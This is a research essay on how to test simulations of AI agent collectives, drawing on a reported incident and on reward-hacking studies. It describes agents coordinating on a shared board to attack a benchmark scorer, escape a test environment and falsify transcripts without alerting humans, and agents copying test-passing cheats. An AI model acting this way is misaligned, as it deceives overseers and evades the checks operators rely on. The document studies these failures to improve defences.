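The group became organised. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents divided larger projects into separate parts, which they called "lanes", and took on different ones. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared resources, with mixed success. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and then went ahead.

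Some agents also put their own tasks at risk to help the rest. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents running out of time and persuaded them to try experiments that might end their own runs. The results were useful only to the agents that remained.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. About 700 agents took part, mostly to learn how the benchmark scored them. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack, over 90% joined quickly. A few refused, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical". METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

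A simulation of this incident could aim to match very different participation rates, depending on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents that used the board, but only 3.5% of all the agents if OpenAI started 20,000. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) describes the 533 as agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, so the 90% figure applies to agents that were already involved. Using it for agents in general would greatly exaggerate the danger.

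### What could a toy model have produced?

A toy model might place 533 agents in a fixed network. In each round, every agent sees how many of its neighbours have joined an attack and decides whether to join. The letter game and the security-alert experiment have a similar design, with a short list of actions and a fixed rule for who sees what.

Such a model could easily reproduce the rapid rise in participation, but so could a model with a different mechanism. For example, either of two mechanisms could raise the share of agents that have joined from 20% to 90% in about seven hours. The agents might respond independently to the same news, with each agent that hasn't yet joined having a 25% chance of joining in any hour. Or they might copy each other, so that the ratio of joiners to non-joiners grows by 64% an hour.

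Independent joining and copying lead to different predictions about how to stop the attack. If only 2% of the agents had joined at the start, independent agents would take about 40 minutes longer to reach 90%, while agents that copied each other would take about five hours longer. Removing the early joiners would therefore be useful only if the others were copying them. Hourly records could help distinguish the two, because halfway through the seven hours, 72% of the independent agents would have joined, compared with 60% of the copiers.

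The evidence on motives favours a shared incentive. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled 97 as wanting access to the scoring system or information about it. It labelled only 25 as following an assignment and 21 as helping other agents (an agent could have several motives). METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. The agents also learned about the attack from each other, so both mechanisms probably contributed.

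The toy model cannot produce most of the other things that made the incident alarming.

| What happened | Could the toy model produce it? | What the modeller would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Participation rose rapidly | Yes | Nothing |
| Isolated agents created a channel | No, because the network is fixed | A shared place that agents can discover and write to |
| A few agents directed many others | No, because agents cannot give instructions | Messages that agents can follow or ignore |
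| Agents divided up the work | Only if the list of actions includes separate jobs | Tasks that agents can split up themselves |
| Agents risked their own tasks for the group | Only if the payoffs include this choice | Separate rewards for an agent's own task and the group's progress |
| Agents invented rules for working together | No, although a rule on the list could spread | Open-ended communication |

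The last row matters because spreading a convention is much easier to model than inventing one. On July 9, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and other agents adopted it. A version of the letter game that included "use a mailbox" as an action might describe how the habit spread, but it could not show that agents would think of mailboxes.

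When a model's design rules out an outcome, the absence of that outcome from the results is not evidence of safety. If agents never attack anyone in a simulation with a fixed network, that might show they are safe while the network stays fixed, but the agents in July 2026 changed their network.

### Rebuilding parts of the incident

Experiments with more freedom have reproduced some of the early steps. In work by Abrahamsson and colleagues, a shared store let agents discover a channel that nobody had told them about. Both partners found the right answer in over 90% of runs with the shared store, but in none when each agent had a private store that worked the same way. This is strong evidence that the shared store made their success possible.

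However, the experiment made discovery easier than it was at OpenAI. The prompt included instructions for using the store, and the tasks included obvious names for the notes, so an agent missing a number called C_A only had to look for a note called C_A. The agents also had only four commands and 20 steps, too few for coordinators to emerge.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that agents began coordinating on a shared message board after one line in a configuration file listed the board. The study did not attempt to reproduce the escape from the test environment, which an offline experiment cannot rebuild.

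Slocum and colleagues covered more of the sequence by dividing it into four steps: misusing shared infrastructure, asking other agents for help, sharing ways around restrictions, and using them to reach outside systems. They ran each step 64 times per model, with one live agent. Where the scenario needed other agents, a program wrote their notes. All four behaviours appeared in publicly available models. The agents rarely asked for help, but did so much more often when told in the prompt that they had learned in training to collaborate with others. How often they asked also depended on the content of the planted notes, and the researchers did not know what OpenAI's agents had seen at that point.

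Two versions of the same model could also behave very differently. In the solution-sharing step, GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents in 2% of runs, even when there were obvious signs of them, while GLM 5.3 did so in 92%.

These experiments test only how a single agent responds to signs of others, which is the second level of validation. The planted notes followed a script, so the live agent could not change what the others did next. The experiments therefore cannot show whether coordinators would emerge or whether hundreds of agents would join an attack. They were also run after the incident, and Slocum and colleagues say they succeeded only because they knew what they were looking for. The results explain a known incident but do not show that anyone could have predicted it.

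### How good a test is one incident?

The incident involved many agents, but it counts as a single run when estimating how often such attacks happen. If an attack occurs in 30% of runs in one simulation and 90% in another, a single real attack favours the second by only three to one. A simulation that always produced an attack would fit even better, since researchers chose this case because an attack occurred. To estimate a rate, they would also need records from similar groups of agents that did nothing wrong.

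There is more evidence about the first step, creating a channel. OpenAI's agents were already using a shared board in June. The company erased it on July 6 when it replaced the software store, and within two days new agents had created two more. The agent that started the main new board did not know about the other. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs a similar episode on another organisation's wiki, and cites a report that agents at the UK AI Security Institute turned a code repository into a message board. These cases make it less likely that the July board was a fluke. They are not fully independent, though, because about 95% of the July attackers ran on one internal model, and OpenAI's agents had used such boards during training since May.

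Events outside the group also affected its growth. OpenAI started more sets of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of them found the board. A modeller who fitted a curve to the number of participants without knowing this would wrongly attribute the growth from these launches to enthusiasm spreading between agents. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped, probably because something external shut them down. The record therefore does not show whether the attack would otherwise have grown or collapsed.

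The records also have gaps. METR had transcripts only from agents that had used the board, so it could not compare them with agents that never found it. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. They estimate that their records cover slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and METR could not rule out having missed subtler changes. Much of the analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

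METR says that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. One acknowledged redaction covered how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model. This gap is serious for a modeller because training to collaborate could explain why the agents organised so readily. METR also had no access to the model, so it could not put the model in a similar situation and change one thing. The case with the best records therefore lacks the main advantage of simulating AI agents, which is that the simulation can use the real model.

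Accounts of the agents' motives also conflict. According to *Deviant Machines*, Hugging Face thought the agents wanted the answers to their tasks, while METR thought they were mainly curious about the scoring. OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had the correct answers but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Simulated agents that seek answers and simulated agents that seek information about the scorer might carry out the same attack but respond differently if the operator explained the scoring rules.

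The publicity is also a problem because models trained after July 2026 may have read about the incident. In a simulation, they may repeat it because they are imitating the reports, or avoid it because they recognise the situation. A deployed copy of the same model might respond the same way, but neither response would show what the original agents would have done.

### Which logs would allow a real test?

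A proper test would need records of every agent the company started, including those that never found the channel. For each agent, investigators would need the model version, prompt, task, time limit, and start and stop times. They could then calculate how often agents find a channel and distinguish the spread of behaviour from the launch of new agents.

Researchers would also need to know what each agent had read before each action. Counting messages shows what agents did, but not what they were responding to. With timed records of both reading and writing, a researcher could compare response functions measured in the real collective with those in the simulation. A dated record of the environment's rules, as Li and Tao propose, would help because what each agent could see may have changed during the incident. The company would have to store these logs where the agents could not alter them.

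Records of ordinary work matter as much as records of disasters. A company could keep the same logs for groups of agents that share storage and finish their tasks without incident. A simulation that matched both kinds of group would be much more convincing than one that matched only a disaster. Investigators would also need controlled access to the original model so they could present it with a recorded situation and change a single detail.

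With such logs, a modeller could fit a simulation to the first two days and make sealed forecasts of what followed. These could cover how many agents join an attack each hour, how much of the work one coordinator assigns, and what the remaining agents do when most of the group suddenly stops. METR has already published the main outcomes up to July 13, so that period is no longer a fair test for anyone who has read its report. But another set of agents rediscovered the board after that date, outside the period METR investigated. Their records would be a better test, if OpenAI kept them and let an independent group score the forecasts.

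## What should reviewers demand?

Few reviewers will have logs that good. They usually have a paper and perhaps some code, and they must decide whether the evidence supports the paper's claim about AI collectives as worded. Modellers have written standards for describing and testing simulations. Ecologists developed the best-known one, and several newer ones concern simulated people, so all of them need some adjustment for claims about AI safety.

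### Describing the model

A reviewer cannot judge a simulation without knowing what the program does. The usual format for describing this is the ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details) protocol, which dates from 2006. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) sets out the latest version, which has seven elements. The ten-agent letter game can illustrate them.

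| Element | Entry for the letter game |
|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | To show that agents can agree without a coordinator. Every run should end in agreement, and each letter should win about half the runs |
| Entities, state variables and scales | Ten agents, each with a memory of up to three letters. Time counts meetings |
| Process overview and scheduling | Two random agents choose at the same time, then each sees and remembers the other's choice |
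| Design concepts | Agreement emerges from copying, and chance enters through the pairings and coin tosses |
| Initialization | All memories are empty |
| Input data | None |
| Submodels | Choose the more common letter in memory, or toss a coin if there is a tie |

Grimm and colleagues want a model's stated purpose to be specific enough for a reader to judge whether the model achieves it. They object to papers that say only that a model "explores" or "investigates" something. If a simulation's purpose is only to explore how AI agents cooperate, any result will satisfy it, and researchers can decide afterwards what it showed.

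By design, ODD does not cover the experiments that researchers run with a model, so a paper could follow the protocol perfectly and still base its conclusions on a single run.

Grimm and colleagues admit that some ODD descriptions are "sloppy, incomplete", mainly because researchers describe the model they have in mind rather than the program they wrote. Zhou He (2026), in *VISA*, argues that the many extensions of ODD have added paperwork without a matching improvement in reproducibility. Zhou He's alternative puts a model into eight tables, which a computer checks against 19 consistency rules. This check can find missing or contradictory entries, but it cannot confirm that the tables describe the program that produced the results.

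### What ODD misses in language-model agents

For a hand-written agent, the last row of the table gives the complete rule. For a language-model agent, the same row might read "ask Claude for a letter", which omits almost everything that affects the answer. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) proposes five additional blocks, which cover the agent's memory and possible actions, the identity its prompt gives it, the model and its settings, the details of each model call, and the validation of the results.

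The block about calls matters most. It records what information goes into the prompt, its wording and order, and how the program turns the reply into an action. Suppose an agent in the letter game replies, "A or B would both be fine." The program could ask again, toss a coin, or take the first letter mentioned. The last method would count every such reply as an A and create a bias that the language model does not have.

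Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations and found none that fully described its main call to the model. Of 306 scores for how the papers explained building prompts and interpreting replies, 77% indicated missing or incomplete information. Only two of 27 papers reported anything about how often the program failed to interpret a reply. These figures are rough because one person did all the scoring with a new scheme.

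To see whether such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt Ashery and colleagues' two-letter game with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The original prompt asks the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer, a detail that is easy to overlook. With this instruction, 7 of 20 populations settled on the letter M. When the prompt addressed the model as a player instead, all 20 did, and they agreed three times faster.

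Six other versions changed details such as the layout of the agent's memory. In each, between 6 and 11 of 20 populations settled on M, and the differences from the original 7 could be due to chance. Those details may still affect the outcome, because with 20 runs per version, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 35% only if the true share rises to about 77%.

A reviewer can test a description by choosing some recorded decisions at random, reconstructing each prompt from the description alone, and comparing it with the prompt in the logs. Filling in every box on a form is not enough to pass this test. If 30 out of 30 prompts match, the description probably gets fewer than about 10% of prompts wrong, by the same rule that applies to runs without failures.

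### Code and logs

Researchers have often published agent-based models without the code. *The Practice of Archiving Model Code of Agent-Based Models* (Janssen, 2017) examined 2,367 publications from 1990 to 2014. Only 236 (10%) made their code available, although the share had risen to about 15% by 2014. Another 69 gave links that had stopped working or required a password, which is nearly a quarter of the publications that pointed readers to code. About half the publications did not name the software they used, and only 6.7% used the ODD protocol.

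These figures are old, and they miss code that authors shared without mentioning it in the paper. But they suggest that journals can influence whether authors share code. Code was available for 42% of papers in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, which strongly encouraged authors to provide enough information for replication, and for none of the 103 papers in *Physica A*. Publicly funded papers were no more likely than the rest to have code available.

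Wilensky and Rand acknowledge that competitors can use shared code to overtake its author. They ask for at least pseudo-code, an outline of the program's steps in ordinary language. Pseudo-code is too little for a safety claim, because it would not have revealed the misread "cc-count" in their own replication.

Authors cannot stop a company from changing or withdrawing a model, so reviewers should not reject a study for that reason. Authors can give the exact model version, its settings and the dates of the runs, and keep every prompt and reply. They can also describe the model's behavior in the past tense, to avoid implying that the current version still behaves that way. If the logs contain a working attack or private data, the authors can show them to a trusted evaluator instead of publishing them.

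### Matching the tests to the claim

Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need stronger tests. They distinguish *exploratory probes*, which suggest what might happen, from *mechanism claims* about why it happens and *policy claims* about what an intervention would achieve. Their taxonomy, TRAILS, lists eight features of the simulated system that researchers could vary, including the model, the agents' memory, the network and the population size. It also lists five features of the prompt used to present that system, such as the prompt's format and the order of its instructions.

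Nobody can test every combination, so Ye and colleagues advise researchers to start with the features most likely to affect the claimed mechanism and to try a wide range of alternatives for each. They also want evidence from several model families before anyone makes a claim about language-model agents in general. The 76-point shift in cooperation they found almost disappeared in one of the four models they tested.

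They also provide a five-step audit card. Suppose a researcher claims that short memories make the purchasing agents more likely to settle on the worse message format.

1. The researcher states the claim and what must stay the same for it to hold, such as the direction of the effect.
2. They list the changes to test and explain which could reasonably matter. Changing who meets whom might alter the effect in a real market, but presenting the same memories as sentences instead of a table should not.
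3. Before seeing any results, they record the alternatives, models, number of runs and standard for success. For example, short memories might have to raise the share of bad outcomes by at least ten percentage points in every layout.
4. They report the size and uncertainty of each effect, because a statistically significant effect may still be too small to meet the standard.
5. They classify the claim as robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

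A claim is *scope-limited* if it holds only under some realistic conditions, such as when agents meet at random. It is *implementation-sensitive* if it depends on a choice that should not matter. The "inconclusive" category prevents authors from calling a result robust when their experiment was too small to detect changes.

The card needs two changes for AI collectives. Ye and colleagues treat a persona's layout as irrelevant to their claims, but for deployed agents the layout may be part of the system under study. The "policy" category is also too broad, because it combines claims about rates, larger populations and safety, which need different evidence.

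Many researchers will object that these tests cost too much. Ye and colleagues reply that modest claims need fewer tests, and that authors can list what they did not test. Researchers can also get more information from the runs they already plan. Suppose a comparison needs 64 runs per condition. Researchers could write 16 versions of the prompt and run each four times, instead of running one version 64 times. The number of model calls would stay about the same, but the results would show whether the effect depends on the wording. If it does, the average will be less precise, but 64 runs of a single prompt would have hidden that uncertainty.

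At the mid-2025 prices that Larooij and Törnberg used, 128 runs with 100 agents would cost between $640 and $12,800, depending on the model. Many laboratories can afford that, though not every student can.

Papers that make policy claims may describe their methods less fully than papers that make claims about mechanisms, when they should describe them more fully. In the review by Downes and colleagues, nine policy papers averaged 0.72 out of 2 for describing their main call to the model, compared with 1.00 for 11 mechanism papers. The samples are small, and the policy papers tended to use more complicated models, which are harder to describe.

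### A recent example

The simulated benchmark market that Dave and colleagues published in October 2026 is a good example of careful testing. It models institutions rather than an AI collective, but most of its checks would work for either.

The researchers asked what happens when evaluators keep benchmark questions private. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between an AI product's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark best matches. In the language-model version, making the questions private narrowed this gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three.

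Dave and colleagues say they expect the simulation to get the direction of each effect and the order of the conditions right, but not the size of any effect. Nobody can observe a real market in which every benchmark is private, so they present the results as hypotheses and say that the simulation does not predict any real market.

They repeated the experiment with companies that followed hand-written rules, using 50 runs per condition instead of 10. The two versions agreed on the direction of the change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks, so the result probably does not depend on how a language model reasons. But both versions used the same scoring code, so their agreement does not rule out a mistake in it.

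Another check isolated the suspected cause. Each benchmark scores a weighted mix of skills, such as reasoning and knowledge, and the private versions weighted them slightly differently from the public ones. In a control, the researchers kept the benchmarks private but used the public weights. Each gap then widened in 40% to 70% of runs, about what chance would produce. With the altered weights, the three gaps that widened did so in all ten language-model runs.

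They also tried two more language models, with three runs per condition. This is a much weaker test, because three runs would all point in the expected direction by chance one time in eight. They did so few runs partly because each one took about an hour with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other models were slower and more expensive.

A reviewer should always ask what a simulation adds to a simple calculation. Dave and colleagues fitted a formula to the starting conditions, and it explained 97% of the variation in how the gaps changed. The full simulation explained only 0.2 percentage points more. They caution that most of this variation comes from the fixed differences in weights, which the formula and the simulation share. A cruder calculation from the companies' starting abilities got the direction wrong for three benchmarks, so the changes during the simulation did matter.

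They also discarded an interesting result. In one run, they introduced news of a cheap rival model, and four of five companies increased their share of spending on research. In three repeats, some companies increased it and others reduced it, so the researchers drew no conclusion about how companies respond to such news.

### What each claim needs

Every claim needs a stated purpose, the exact model version, complete prompts, available code and the number of runs. Published standards support all of these requirements. The table adds the minimum evidence for each kind of claim. Items with an asterisk are inferences from the experiments and calculations in earlier sections, and the rest come from published standards.

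| Claim | Minimum evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| It can happen | A check that the program works as described; complete logs of at least one run in which it happened\*; a comparison with single agents if the claim is about groups\* | "Agents running this model did X in this setting" |
| A mechanism causes it | Runs that change only the suspected cause; a simple baseline; several wordings and structures; criteria registered in advance; a second model family for any general claim; an independent rebuild before anyone treats the cause as settled\* | "In this simulation, X made Y more likely" |
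| It happens at a certain rate | Enough runs for the stated precision\*; tasks and prompts sampled from real use\*; a sealed forecast that beats a simple baseline\*; a new measurement for each model version\* | "This version failed in 10% of runs under these conditions (95% interval: 5% to 15%)" |
| It changes with population size | Five or six sizes, each a fixed multiple of the last\*; a statement of what stays fixed\*; enough time per agent at every size\*; a sealed forecast for a larger population before any extrapolation\* | "From 4 to 128 agents, with three contacts each, failures became more common" |
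| A particular collective is safe | Failure rates measured in the system as deployed\*; a deliberate search for failures\*; limits that do not rely on the agents' good behaviour\*; monitoring after deployment\* | "We found no failures in 300 runs, so the rate in this test is probably below 1% per run" |

The requirements for showing that something can happen are deliberately light. Ye and colleagues want even an exploratory probe to show that its result does not depend on a single prompt, seed or model. That is sensible for a hypothesis about society, but too strict for a warning about AI agents. If the logs show a group of agents escaping from a test environment, those agents can escape, even if a different prompt would have prevented it. The researchers still have to rule out a bug, such as a program that delivered a message no agent sent.

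A light standard also protects exploratory work from excessive paperwork. Downes and colleagues needed only a configuration file and a results section to document their own experiment, though they have not measured the burden on other researchers.

Estimating a rate takes many more runs. If the true failure rate is p, the number of runs needed for a 95% margin of error of d is about

n = 1.96<sup>2</sup> × p(1 − p) / d<sup>2</sup>.

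Estimating a 10% failure rate with a margin of error of five percentage points requires about 140 runs, and a margin of two points requires about 860. Researchers who cannot do that many runs should make a weaker claim. A paper that reports three failures in 20 runs can be useful, as long as nobody presents 15% as the failure rate of a deployed system.

Recording predictions in advance makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which researchers fix their analysis before the model they will run it on exists. They specify the prompts, the settings, the rules for interpreting replies, the outcome formula and the rule for deciding which future model qualifies. The rapid replacement of models becomes an advantage because nobody can try out analyses on a model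 that does not exist yet.

Preregistered tests on a newer model suit general claims about language-model agents better than claims about one product. Such a test on Claude Opus 4.5 would have failed to confirm much of what Shen and colleagues found in teams running on Opus 4.1, but their warning about Opus 4.1 would still have been correct.

Independent replication is the most demanding item in the table, though it is becoming easier. Language models have turned descriptions of two simulations into working programs in another programming language, and an AI system could rebuild a model this way during peer review. The reviewer would have to watch for the possibility that the AI system saw the original code in training, or that it filled a gap in the description with the same unstated assumption the authors made. Wilensky and Rand ask replicators to report how much contact they had with the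 original authors and how closely they studied the code, and the same questions apply to an AI system.

When a government or company bases a decision on a simulation, someone should also answer for that use. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) calls for reports on how developers build and deploy such simulations. It focuses mainly on the people that simulations are supposed to represent, but its call for accountability applies equally to simulations of AI agents.

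### When to act on a weak result

Ye and colleagues say that higher stakes call for stronger evidence. This is right for claims that a system is safe, but it can be dangerous for warnings. If reviewers demand more tests of a possible failure because it would be catastrophic, the most serious warnings will take the longest to publish.

Whether to believe a claim and whether to act on it are separate questions. Suppose a precaution costs C and would reliably prevent a harm that costs H. If p is the probability that the harm would otherwise occur, the precaution is worth its cost on average when

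pH > C.

For example, a researcher runs a simulation five times with one prompt and one model. In two runs, the agents leave messages in a shared folder and use them to get around a restriction. The company that deploys these agents could give them private folders for $2,000 in total. If an incident would cost $1 million, the folders are worth buying as long as the chance of an incident is above 0.2%. The company should not insist on a $10,000 audit first, because it would cost five times as much as the folders.

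If the only remedy is to cancel a project worth $400,000, the chance of an incident would have to exceed 40% to justify cancelling. Two bad runs out of five do not establish that, because the 40% failure rate applies to the simulation, not the deployed system. Here the audit is worth its cost, and the company could pause the riskiest part of the project until the results arrive.

A weakly audited result from a cheap simulation should therefore prompt action when the logs show a real failure, the possible harm is large, and the company can take a precaution that is inexpensive and easy to reverse. The precaution must not create a comparable risk. Private folders, for instance, would be a poor choice if they prevented a monitor from seeing what the agents wrote.

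False alarms still cost money. A company that spends $2,000 on each of 50 such warnings a year spends $100,000, which is worthwhile if the precautions prevent at least one $1 million incident every ten years. Companies should keep testing after they act and remove precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

This reasoning does not justify removing a safeguard after a few runs without failures. Five such runs cannot rule out a failure rate of 45%, even in the simulation. But a researcher who sees two failures in five runs can report them to the developer the same day, as long as the researcher also says that there were only five runs and that nobody has tried another prompt or model.

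## How does a strong recent study measure up?

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents learn to cheat from each other. *Reward hacking* means passing an automated check by cheating instead of doing the task. The study meets more of the standards above than most, and its results are alarming. But some results come from thousands of separate trials and others from a handful of networks, so each claim needs to be assessed separately.

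### The design

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong answer in its visible tests, so a correct program always failed a test. For example, a test might expect 3 from a function that should return 2. The problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark built by altering the tests of existing problems. The instructions prohibited changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to write ABORT if they could not complete the task. An honest agent had to fail a test or give up, while a cheating agent could write code that returned 3 just for the input in that test.

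In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Most entries were labeled either "accepted" or "rejected", depending on whether the code passed the visible tests. Vaid could plant a cheat in this record, leave it out, or change its label.

In the largest experiment, 12 networks of 256 agents each worked for four rounds. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Some networks were lattices, in which an agent's neighbours were often neighbours of each other, and the rest had random links. In some networks, honest agents posted warnings about the cheat.

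| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| In a network, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In a network, without a cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network where honest agents posted warnings | 12% |
| In a network where honest agents stayed silent | 30% |

The total of 20,111 counts an agent again in every round. Without those repeats, there were at most about 12,400 agents.

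### Does seeing a cheat cause cheating?

The evidence that agents copy cheats is strong. In one experiment, agents saw the same cheat labelled accepted, labelled rejected, or without a label, with 84 agents in each condition. Nearly all the agents who saw it labelled accepted copied it, as did most of those who saw it labelled rejected. In another experiment, agents copied less when told that an audit had reversed the acceptance. An early comparison was flawed because it removed both the label and the sentence explaining it, so Vaid ran a follow-up experiment that removed them one at a time.

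The measurements look reliable too. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models that were not told the experimental condition checked every flagged submission and a tenth of the others. In the first experiment, 78% of the flags were correct. After Vaid revised the program, more than 99% were correct in the next six experiments.

Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, the analysis code and a predicted range for each result. However, these records are in the project's own repository, and Vaid plans to release them with the data and code only when a journal publishes the article. Until then, nobody outside the project can check the predictions or rerun the program.

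Other researchers have found similar copying with different methods. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on coding problems until they cheated, then gave those models' code to other agents as examples. Several much stronger models copied the cheats. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told purchasing agents to use only environmentally certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. All 12 models broke the rule much more often when given information about what had happened to other agents, such as one that escaped an audit.

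### One sentence in the instructions

In the first round, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid describes this cheating as spontaneous because the shared record was still empty. But the agents had read a sentence explaining that a submission is labelled accepted if it passes the visible tests, and that sentence seems to account for nearly all of the early cheating.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
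|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% | 44% (30 of 68) |
| In a team with an empty record | 6% (4 of 68) | 33% |

These figures come from three experiments, so the smaller differences between them mean little. But adding the sentence greatly increased cheating, whether agents worked alone or in teams, and working in a team did not increase it. The cheating was spontaneous only in the sense that nobody had shown the agents how to cheat. More accurately, many of these agents cheat when told that an automated test decides whether their work is accepted.

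That is a real hazard, because many software teams do accept code on the basis of automated tests. However, the rise from 7% to 94% has two causes, the sentence and the accepted cheat. In a later experiment that kept the sentence in every condition, one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%, so the effect of seeing the cheat was about 52 percentage points there, not 87.

The missing baseline matters even more for one of Vaid's claims about rejected cheats. When an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw it cheated. The experiment had no group that saw no cheat, so this figure alone doesn't show that the reviewer failed to prevent copying. Agents that had read the acceptance sentence cheated 33% to 44% of the time without any example to copy. If the agents in the reviewer experiment were as likely to cheat without an example, seeing the rejected cheat made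 no difference. The experiments that changed only the label are better evidence that rejection offers limited protection.

Vaid also reports that cheating carries over to new tasks. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. This is a fair comparison, but the new task was another programming problem with a faulty test, in the same conversation. The agents could still read the earlier cheat, so the result does not show that they had changed in any lasting way.

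None of these percentages should be expected to hold for other instructions or other kinds of work. Zhong and colleagues found that stricter instructions reduced cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5 from 92% to 1% on one set of problems. With the same kind of faulty test that Vaid used, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of short programming problems, the only kind in Vaid's study, and on 76% of tasks in larger codebases.

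### Twelve networks

Vaid used only two problems in the network experiment. Four networks worked on one of them, and all 3,055 of their submissions followed the rules. Up to 24 agents in these networks had a planted cheater as a neighbour. At the 44% rate in the table, about ten of them would have cheated in the first round alone. Whether a cheat spread at all therefore depended on the problem, and two problems are too few to estimate how often it would spread on others.

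In the remaining eight networks, the planted cheater was probably not the main source of the cheating. Each network had 191 agents running on a language model, and the other 65 positions presumably held the planted cheater and scripted honest agents. Only the cheater's six neighbours, about 3% of the 191, could have seen a cheat in the first round, but 11% cheated in that round. At least seven in ten of those cheats therefore came from agents that had not seen anyone cheat. Every network Vaid reports had a planted cheater, so we cannot tell how much difference it made.

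The contrast between 44% and 2% also has a weakness, because after the first round the agents' own behaviour determined who had a cheating neighbour. Suppose an agent cheats without an example, a neighbour copies it, and the first agent then cheats again. The first agent now counts as cheating with a cheating neighbour, although it did not need one. The planted records show that copying is real, so this effect cannot explain the whole gap, but it makes the gap an unreliable measure of how much copying took place.

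The test of warnings compares four networks that had them with four that didn't, with 764 live agents on each side. If the correlation between agents in the same network is 0.1, those 764 provide only as much information as 38 independent agents, so it is safer to compare whole networks. Eight networks can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so even if all four networks with warnings had less cheating than all four without, that result would occur by chance one time in 70. The comparison is fairly good evidence that warnings helped on this problem, but a poor basis for predicting how much they would help elsewhere.

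In Vaid's smaller experiments, a warning in the team chat reduced copying if the system had not yet accepted the cheat, but mostly failed afterwards. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) independently supports early warnings. In its experiments, ideas that otherwise spread from agent to agent did not spread to agents that had received an explicit warning about such ideas.

Outcomes can also vary widely between identical networks. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) simulated networks of 30 agents that decided whether to believe a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston. Under some conditions, the belief took over in some runs and stalled in others, with few results in between. If cheating behaves like this and takes over in half of all networks, four networks have a one-in-eight chance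 of all ending the same way. The network's layout also affected how far the belief spread, which was an average of 67% of agents in clustered networks and 43% in random ones. Vaid's eight informative networks are too few to show whether the same is true of cheating.

### Which models copy?

About four-fifths of Vaid's agents, including all those in the networks, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Three later experiments repeated the main conditions with other models, and the results differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 runs where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

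By the rule of three, used for events that have not yet been observed, 84 runs without a cheat are compatible with a cheating rate of up to about 3.6%. The true uncertainty is larger, because most of Vaid's experiments used only 14 problems, with six runs of each. Opus 5.5 does cheat in other settings. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for the model on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios.

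Hu and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking of model families. The table shows how often three models cheated after reading ten submissions from an agent that had learned to use a settings file to make failed tests look like passes. The last column covers only cases where the model's first attempt failed and it could try again.

| Model | Cheated on the first attempt | Cheated after a failed attempt |
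|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% |

The figures for later attempts are rough, with standard deviations of 10 to 16 percentage points between repeats. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different model versions, cheats and instructions. GPT-5.5 appeared very unlikely to copy cheats until its first attempt failed. Together, the studies show that a company cannot rely on its choice of model family to keep its agents from copying cheats.

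### What can we say about 10,000 agents?

The study supports the warning that, in a collective of 10,000 agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, agents that see an accepted cheat can copy it, even if their instructions prohibit cheating. This claim needs only the evidence required for the first two rows of the table of claims, which cover whether something can happen and what causes it. The warning applies to programming tasks like Vaid's, and copying is not inevitable even there, since it did not occur in the four silent networks.

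The warning is also strong enough to justify a precaution that takes little effort. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero but also made agents worse at legitimate tasks, so a company should check how much performance it loses.

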